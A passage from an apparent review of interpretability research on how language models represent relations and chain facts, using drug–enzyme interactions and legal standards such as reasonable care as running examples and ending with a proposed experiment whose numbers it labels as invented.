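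The explanation is that a two-step question requires the two facts in different layers. The lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to apply the second relation to it. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. So a fact that appeared only on its own in training is available in the lower layers, but the upper layers have never learned to use it.

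Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's state for a bridge entity it had inferred with its state for the same entity when named in the input. The two vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. They then trained a model that runs the same layers twice, which forces it to use one format for both. The similarity rose to 0.81. On two-step questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training, accuracy rose to 97% when training had included two-step questions that used the first fact, and to 84% when it hadn't. With Wikidata facts written as sentences, accuracy was 79% and 66% respectively.

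These are small models, and a large language model is trained on most well-known facts in many contexts. Newly published facts are more worrying, because a model might learn from a new drug's label that CYP3A4 breaks it down and still fail to use that fact as the second step. Writing out the reasoning should help, because once the model has written "CYP3A4", the name becomes ordinary input.

### Adding function vectors

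Function vectors avoid the problem of incompatible formats, since a researcher adds all of them at the same place. Todd and colleagues tested whether one could build a vector for a combined task from the vectors for its parts. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item, give the capital of the first, copy the last, or give the capital of the last. They built a vector for the last of these tasks from the other three:

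last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

The subtraction is meant to remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The paper does the same for seven other operations in GPT-J. The table compares the sum with a function vector taken directly from examples of the combined task, and with a prompt containing ten such examples.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Direct vector | Sum of vectors |
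|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum for capitals is the most impressive, with nearly double the accuracy the model reaches with examples. The sums for antonyms and French hardly work, and those for past tenses and plurals reach only about a third of the accuracy with examples.

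Even the successful sums do not chain two facts. One part of the task selects a word from the list and the other transforms it. Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums may work because different mechanisms handle the two parts. The order of the parts also doesn't matter here, since taking the last country and finding its capital gives the same answer as finding every country's capital and taking the last one.

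In most chains, order does matter. Adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1,418, while doubling first gives 1,408. The sum of a vector for "add 10" and a vector for "double" would be the same in either order, just as the sum for diltiazem and simvastatin was. To represent the order of a chain, the vectors would need something like roles for "first step" and "second step".

### Whether the model takes the steps at all

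Even if a model can represent a chain, it may not go through the chain when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested this in an early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, using LLaMA-2 and 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

For the first step, they replaced another song with "Superstition" and checked whether Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, became easier to read from the hidden state at the end of the description. At the best layer, the bridge entity became easier to read in about 70% of cases. For the second step, they strengthened the bridge entity in the hidden state and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60% of cases. Both tests succeeded on the same case about 40% of the time,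 compared with 25% by chance.

The results behind these averages varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of question types, Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of both steps in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. The tests show only that a two-step route exists, and the model may still rely mainly on a different route.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both routes in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). Their prompts contain ten examples of a combined task without naming either step, so a model might see "bogus" followed by "auténtico" and have to infer that the task is to translate the antonym into Spanish. They studied cases in which Llama 3 3B could do each step separately and also got the combined answer right. They then used the logit lens to check whether the intermediate answer, here "authentic", appeared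 at any layer.

For antonyms in Spanish, the intermediate answer nearly always appeared. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared, although the model answered correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each case by the reciprocal of the intermediate answer's best rank, so the score was 1 if it was the top token at some layer and 0.5 if its best rank was second. In 82% of cases, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model's accuracy had little to do with whether the intermediate answer appeared.

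The geometry of the combined task did predict the route. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one constant offset per task, from the input's vector before the first layer to the output layer's vector for the final answer. The better this offset fitted, the less often the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. The fit of a matrix predicted the route less well, with an average r² of 0.53 across the models. A model may therefore treat "film to director's birth year" as a single relation with its own simple form. If "is contraindicated with" is such a relation for clarithromycin and simvastatin, the model can link the two drugs without going through CYP3A4.

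The correlation is based on only 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, and it fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the hidden states. It also can't show whether the simple geometry causes the model to take the direct route, because training data that often mention the two ends of a chain together could plausibly produce both the geometry and the direct route.

To check that the model uses its intermediate answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the hidden state where the antonym was most readable in a task with German answers and inserted it into a task with a different word and Spanish answers. The Spanish translation of the inserted antonym became more likely, so the patch carried the antonym and the model used it. The German translation also became more likely, so a patch at the bridge entity can transfer more than the entity. The patched state must also have contained either the finished German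 answer or a signal to translate into German, perhaps a function vector.

A model that can do both steps separately may still fail to combine them. Across four tasks, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, failed on 39% of the combined questions for which it could do every step. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, failed on 18%. GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers without writing out its reasoning first, failed on 49%.

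### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model follows a chain of relations step by step, the bridge entity should appear in its layers before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four steps. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt, has the model describe that state, and checks which entities the description mentions.

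On two-step questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order, with the bridge entity becoming readable at the subject's token around layer 5, on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-step questions the order reversed, with the answer becoming readable at about layer 4 and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not always work through a chain one link at a time. They suggest that a model recalls many related facts in parallel and that later attention layers select the answer.

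The reversal is less clear in GPT-J. On four-step questions, its final answer appeared earlier than the bridge entities did at the last token, but still several layers later than the first bridge entity did at the subject's token. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early hidden states at the last few tokens, the effect on the answer was strong in GPT-J but much weaker in Llama 3, where the reversal is clearer. So the early appearance of an answer in Llama 3 may have little influence on the model's final output.

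Patchscopes also complicates interpretation because the model keeps computing after the researcher inserts the hidden state. A state that represents only Stevie Wonder could produce a description that mentions his mother. The method can therefore show an answer at a layer where the model has only the information needed to find it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The studies of chains discussed so far mostly looked for the bridge entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a case where they could also see the operation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

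To trace the computation, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates the original's multi-layer perceptrons with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable concept. They identified the features that contributed to the answer, grouped similar ones by hand and drew a graph of how they affect each other. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The two paths meet in the features that promote "Austin".

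They then tested the graph by changing these features in the original model.

| Intervention | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes | capitals of other states |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes | "Austin" loses support |
| Suppress "say a capital" | "Austin" loses support | words that are not capitals |
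| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Texas" suppressed, "California" activated | "Sacramento" |

The state and the operation are therefore at least partly separate, and each affects the answer as expected. This is encouraging for medicine, because a model with separate features for "CYP3A4" and "inhibits" would be much easier to check than one that represented only the combined fact.

However, the word "capital" appears in the prompt, so the "capital" features, like the relation-specific neurons, may only reflect the wording of the question. "Texas" is the only step the model had to infer. The swap from Texas to California also changed the entity and left the operation the same. A closer test of our problem would replace the "capital" features with "largest city" features and check whether the answer changes from Austin to Houston.

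Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original and reuses its attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information where it did. If the model matched relations to the right subjects mainly through where it attends, this method could miss that.

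### When a readout finds no intermediate step

Suppose a model advises against combining clarithromycin and simvastatin, and a researcher finds neither "CYP3A4" nor "inhibits" in its hidden states. The model may have gone directly from the drugs to the warning, as Llama 3 apparently did from films to birth years. Or it may have used the enzyme as an intermediate step but represented it in a form the readout cannot detect, or at a token the researcher did not check.

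How much the failed readout tells us depends on how often the method finds steps that the model really takes. Take some invented numbers. Before the test, the researcher considers a direct and a stepwise route equally likely. The readout finds the enzyme in 60% of stepwise cases and, because the model may represent CYP3A4 without using it, in 10% of direct ones. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model took the direct route is

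0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%.

The failure raises the probability only from 50% to 69%. If the readout found the enzyme in 95% of stepwise cases, the same failure would raise it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

To estimate the detection rate, the researcher needs cases in which the model very probably used the enzyme as an intermediate step. Good candidates are pairs of drugs that texts rarely mention together, although each drug's effect on CYP3A4 is well known. The model is unlikely to have memorised their interaction, so a correct answer probably came from combining the two facts. If the readout regularly finds the enzyme and the relation for those pairs but not for clarithromycin and simvastatin, the researcher has good evidence that the model recalled that pair's well-known interaction.

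The advice would still be right, but "because clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4" would not describe how the model reached it. Successfully reading out the intermediate step would not show that the answer depended on it, because a direct route can operate alongside the stepwise one, as it did for Dallas. The researcher would have to suppress that step and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer remains.

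## Mechanisms, contraindications and legal standards

Nobody appears to have published a linear relational embedding, function vector or task vector for "inhibits", "is contraindicated with" or a legal standard such as reasonable care. Nine searches of the field's main preprint server, four on medicine and five on law, had found none by October 2026, but they did not cover medical journals.

There are plenty of medical relations to test. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US collection of medical vocabularies, links its terms by hundreds of kinds of relation. *Improving Biomedical Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge* (2021) turned more than 900 of them into fill-in-the-blank questions, such as what apraclonidine may prevent. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), a language model labels pairs of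 medical codes with relations that include "contraindicated_with" and "interacts_with". But in both papers the relation is a label in a text or a database rather than something in a hidden state. The studies that look inside models concern drug classes, diseases and legal fact patterns.

### Drug classes in Llama

The closest study to our example is *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave models two-choice questions about drug classes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 90% correctly. In one question, the model must choose whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels). If "vasoconstrictor" is replaced with "bronchoconstrictor", the right answer changes from ergotamine to araldite.

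Khwaja and colleagues patched activations from the first version into the second. On their scale, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the first answer. Patching the multi-layer perceptrons over a window of about ten layers had an average maximum effect of 0.76 at the tokens of the class name, nearly as much as the 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. The effects at the class name came from early layers and were strongest in the middle of the name, not at its end. The experiment therefore locates where the model identifies the class in the question, but doesn't show how it links ergotamine to that class.

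Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish alpha-agonists, which activate a receptor, from alpha-antagonists, which block it. This is the closest published contrast to "induces" and "inhibits". Probes on single tokens of the class name did little better than chance, while probes on the sum of its tokens were almost perfect, even before the first layer. They conclude that the meaning is spread across the tokens and already present in the embeddings.

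A simpler explanation is that the probe only had to tell two nearly constant vectors apart. Before its first layer, a Llama model represents each token with the same vector wherever it occurs, so the sum for "adrenergic alpha-agonists" is practically the same in all 300 prompts about that class. The probe would have done as well on any two names with different tokens. It would be better to train the probe on agonists and antagonists of one receptor and test it on those of another, or to read the hidden state at "ergotamine" when the prompt doesn't name the class. Khwaja and colleagues leave individual drugs to future work.

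Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked at individual drugs in five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. They grouped the drugs by mechanism and by medical specialty, and measured whether each drug's hidden state was closer to its own group than to the next nearest group. In most of the models, the drugs clustered more by specialty than by mechanism. A map that picks up the dominant grouping could easily treat clarithromycin, an inhibitor, and rifampicin, an inducer, alike because both are antibiotics. The hidden states may still encode mechanism, since a direction can separate inhibitors from inducers even if it contributes little to the overall distances. Marinescu and colleagues computed those distances after a nonlinear projection, which can distort them.

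Lindsey and colleagues include a medical diagnosis among their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unstated step in the diagnosis is a disease, which is a bridge entity like Texas.

### Drug targets as an offset

An older kind of model comes closer to "inhibits" as a relation. Yamagiwa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings*, used vectors trained on about 30 million abstracts of biomedical papers, with one fixed vector for each drug and gene. They took 6,645 pairs of a drug d and a gene g whose protein the drug acts on, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

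v = average of (u_g − u_d).

When Yamagiwa and colleagues added v to a drug's vector, the nearest of about 145,000 genes was a correct target 30% of the time, and at least one of the ten nearest was correct 65% of the time. Guessing with a preference for genes that many drugs target scored 2% and 14%, respectively. When they computed a separate v for each biological pathway, the nearest gene was correct about half the time.

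These are good results for a single vector, but we can rewrite the formula as

v = average of u_g − average of u_d.

Shuffling the genes among the drugs would leave v unchanged, because the right-hand side doesn't depend on which gene is paired with which drug. The vector therefore encodes a general step from drugs to genes, and the choice of gene depends on which genes the drug's own vector already lies near. This is a very pure case of the property reading. The relation is also only "acts on", which covers both drugs that block a protein and drugs that activate it.

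### Legal fact patterns and legal neurons

Legal researchers already have a list of the recurring fact patterns, called factors, that trade secret disputes depend on. Each factor favours one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the plaintiff took security measures and weaker if competitors already knew the information. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters represent 26 such factors.

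A language model wrote about 7,000 short passages that each express a factor, and 901 that express none. A probe then ranked the passages using hidden states averaged over each passage. Its score is the share of pairs in which it ranked a passage with the factor above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For every factor in every model, the probe scored at least 0.998 at its best layer.

However, a classifier that counted only words and pairs of adjacent words also did almost perfectly. Zhang and Ashley say that their probes do not separate the factor from the wording that expresses it.

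Zhang and Ashley then tried to narrow the signal down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. One well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average, while five random features scored between 0.53 and 0.58. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best feature for "the defendant reverse-engineered it". The two facts differ legally because a defendant who could have reverse-engineered a product may have stolen the design instead. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any features, so we don't know whether the models use them.

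*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* has the opposite strength, because it intervenes without identifying what the neurons represent. In this study, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by

h × ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's output and P is the probability of the correct answer. This estimates how much P would fall if the neuron were silent. They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero in seven models, on benchmarks that include Chinese, US and Swiss legal questions. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from 64.5% to zero. Disabling as many random neurons left it at 59.9%.

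A model that had lost only its knowledge of law would still guess some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero probably means the model had stopped giving valid answers. Disabling random neurons, which served as the control, also had large and inconsistent effects. On the Swiss questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14.2% to 43.6% and cut that of a Gemma model from 39.8% to 7.4%. This makes it hard to attribute the changes to legal reasoning.

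Disabling the neurons for one task mostly harmed only that task once Onami and colleagues spared the neurons that matter for all seven of their tasks, which also included mathematics, medicine and translation. In three models, the neurons for one legal benchmark also had a weak tendency to matter for the other two. Legal questions from different countries may therefore share something, but it could just as easily be legal vocabulary as a way of reasoning.

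*Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (2024) compares a general model with two versions trained on legal texts. It examines how their attention heads process the words for legal concepts in seven passages, so it too is about concepts rather than applying a legal standard.

### Why expert relations are harder than capitals

Unlike a country, which has one capital, a drug may have many targets. The drugs in Yamagiwa and colleagues' data have 2.9 target genes on average, and *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found medical questions in the UMLS with hundreds of correct answers. A linear relational embedding gives only one vector per subject. If a researcher fits it by least squares to two correct objects, it can at best return their average, which may not represent either object.

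For example, suppose the output layer's vectors are (1, 0) for CYP3A4, (0, 1) for the transporter OATP1B1 and (0.8, 0.8) for the word "protein". Clarithromycin inhibits both the enzyme and the transporter, so the map returns the average of their vectors, (0.5, 0.5). The dot products are 0.5 for CYP3A4, 0.5 for OATP1B1 and 0.8 for "protein", so "protein" scores highest. The Jacobian method avoids this error because it follows the model's own top answer, but it misses the transporter.

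Some expert relations are also opposites that take the same object, such as "inhibits" and "induces", so their decoders should not often agree. Other relations can both hold for the same pair of drugs. Clarithromycin is contraindicated with simvastatin and also interacts with it, so decoders for these two relations should often agree. A researcher has to decide which overlaps are pharmacologically valid before looking at the results.

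A triple also has no place for the dose or the patient. Diltiazem is acceptable with 10 mg of simvastatin but not with 40 mg. These models process text from left to right, so in "simvastatin 40 mg" the hidden state at "simvastatin" can't contain the dose, and a map for this relation would have to start from a later token. Models may not represent quantities such as dose and age linearly. Marinescu and colleagues found that at one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the representation of a patient's age jumps between 17 and 18, so a linear map fitted to adults could go wrong for children. Their attempt to locate dosage knowledge in the model was inconclusive.

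First-token scoring is unreliable for medical answers because medical names often have several tokens. Meng and colleagues built a set of questions on 19 medical relations and found that only 2.6% of the answers were a single token, compared with 98% and 100% in two general sets. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) also reports that most of its medical names have several tokens. Khwaja and colleagues used two-choice questions partly to avoid this problem. Names can also give the answer away, as when the question is what magnesium chloride may prevent and the answer is magnesium deficiency. Meng and colleagues therefore made a harder subset with less overlap between question and answer.

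Reasonable care doesn't fit the format because it is a judgment that depends on all the facts together, so there is no object for a map to return. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) explains that statutes often state general standards, which courts interpret for particular situations and may change in the process. Driving at 50 km/h may be careful on an empty road but careless in fog outside a school.

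*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes another legal route to the same judgment, *res ipsa loquitur*, which presumes carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through negligence. The doctrine can help a patient who can't prove how a surgical pad came to be left in her abdomen. A model could produce "careless" in this case without evaluating any precautions, just as it could produce "contraindicated" for gemfibrozil without using information about CYP3A4.

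### A test for "inhibits"

The following test is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and all the numbers are invented.

The researcher starts with a regulator's tables of which drugs inhibit, induce or are substrates of (are broken down by) each of several enzymes. From these the researcher picks test drugs that each inhibit one enzyme, induce a second and are a substrate of a third. The researcher then fits three decoders, one for each relation, on other drugs and uses each decoder to predict an enzyme for every test drug. Predictions are scored on the enzyme's whole name, not just its first token.

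Each test drug has a different correct enzyme for each relation, so cross-evaluation can distinguish the relation from a general association. The table shows how often each decoder might output each of the three enzymes under the two hypotheses.

| What the decoders capture (invented numbers) | Decoder for | Names the enzyme the drug inhibits | Names the enzyme the drug induces | Names the enzyme that breaks the drug down |
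|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relation | inhibits | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| The relation | induces | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| The relation | is a substrate of | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Only an associated enzyme | inhibits | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| Only an associated enzyme | induces | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| Only an associated enzyme | is a substrate of | 35% | 15% | 40% |

To summarise such a table, the researcher can subtract the average of the six wrong-relation scores from the average of the three right-relation scores. If the decoders capture the relations, this gives

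(80 + 75 + 85)/3 − (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5)/6 = 80 − 5 = 75 points.

If they capture only an associated enzyme, it gives

(35 + 15 + 40)/3 − (15 + 40 + 35 + 40 + 35 + 15)/6 = 30 − 30 = 0.

The second result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because whenever the three decoders behave identically, each column contributes the same value to both averages and the difference is zero. Without the cross-evaluation, the 40% for substrates might have looked like partial success.

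A majority-answer baseline is still necessary for the whole table. If most of the test drugs inhibit one enzyme and most of them induce another, three decoders that ignore the drug and always give the most common enzyme for their relation will also score high on the diagonal. The researcher can prevent this by choosing drugs so that every enzyme is equally common as an answer to each relation.

That may leave very few drugs. If 12 remain and the three enzymes are equally likely, guessing would get at least seven right (58%) about 7% of the time, so a score of 58% would be weak evidence.

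### Swapping "inhibits" for "induces"

Good scores in the table would show that each decoder is specific to its relation, but the researcher chose which decoder to use each time. The second half of the test uses a question that names no relation, such as "A patient who takes drug B starts drug A. Will the level of B's active form rise, fall or stay the same?" Drug A inhibits an enzyme. The researcher averages the hidden states at the names of drugs that induce that enzyme, subtracts the average for drugs that inhibit it, and adds the difference to the hidden state at drug A's name.

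If the model works through the mechanism, the effect of this swap should depend on drug B. Let e be −1 if A inhibits the enzyme and 1 if A induces it. Let k be 1 if the enzyme breaks down the active form of B, −1 if the enzyme produces that active form, as happens with some drugs, and 0 if it does neither. The direction in which the level changes is then

−e × k.

The swap changes e from −1 to 1, which leads to these predictions:

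| Role of the enzyme for drug B | Before the swap | After the swap | If the vector only promotes "fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks down the active form | rise | fall | fall |
| Produces the active form | fall | rise | fall |
| None | same | same | fall |

A researcher who tested only drugs like simvastatin would see just the first row, where a vector that promotes the word "fall" does as well as one that changes the relation. The other two rows distinguish the two vectors. The researcher should also ask which enzyme drug A affects and what it treats, since neither answer should change.

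The questions should have equal numbers of each answer, so that the majority baseline is only one in three.

The data used to compute the vector must exclude every drug in the test, and preferably their whole class, so that the vector can't depend on name endings. Invented drugs are also useful because the model can't have memorised their interactions, but the prompt then has to state the relation. A swap that works for both real and invented drugs is more convincing than one that works for only one kind.

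Finally, the researcher should fit the vector on one format, such as plain sentences, and test it on others, such as lettered multiple-choice questions and doctors' notes. Success across formats would be strong evidence that the vector encodes the relation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same relation can point in different directions depending on the format.

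### From enzymes to reasonable care

This test would work almost unchanged for some legal relations. The US Supreme Court reaffirmed the central holding of *Roe v. Wade* in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) and overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). "Reaffirms" and "overrules" are opposite relations to the same object, like "induces" and "inhibits". *Dobbs* also overruled *Casey*, so it has two correct objects for "overrules". A researcher could fit decoders for both relations and cross-evaluate them. Swapping the relations should then change whether the model treats the older case as good law.

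For the factors that Zhang and Ashley studied, the comparison with a word-count classifier is the most important part to keep. They suggest testing passages that change the facts but keep the wording, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. A word-count classifier would do poorly on such passages, so a probe that succeeded on them would have to use information about who did what as well as vocabulary.

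For reasonable care, the cross-evaluation table drops out because there is no object to name. One could instead identify the standard by which facts the answer depends on. Under negligence, a company that gave a clear warning is less likely to be liable than one that gave none. Under strict liability, which applies to some activities regardless of care, the warning should make little or no difference. The researcher can therefore give the model two versions of a case, with and without the warning, and compute

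D = P(liable, no warning) − P(liable, warning).

In another example with invented numbers, D under negligence might be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Inserting a vector for strict liability should bring D close to zero, for example 0.9 − 0.9. A vector that only made "liable" more likely might give 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, so the warning would still affect the answer. The unseen cases, new formats and balanced answers can be used here without change.

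In the drug test, pharmacology determines every entry in the table of predictions. The legal test has no such answer key, because no formula states how far a warning makes up for a dangerous design. How much the warning counts depends on other facts, such as whether the customer could read it. When the model's answer to a close case differs from the researcher's, it may misapply the standard, or it may rest on a different but defensible weighing of the facts.

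Lawyers can disagree about which comparison the standard requires. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, Mihailis Diamantis has proposed judging whether an AI system performed reasonably by comparing it with both humans and other algorithms. A self-driving car might do better than a human driver but worse than most other software, so the proposed standard would have to weigh the two comparisons.
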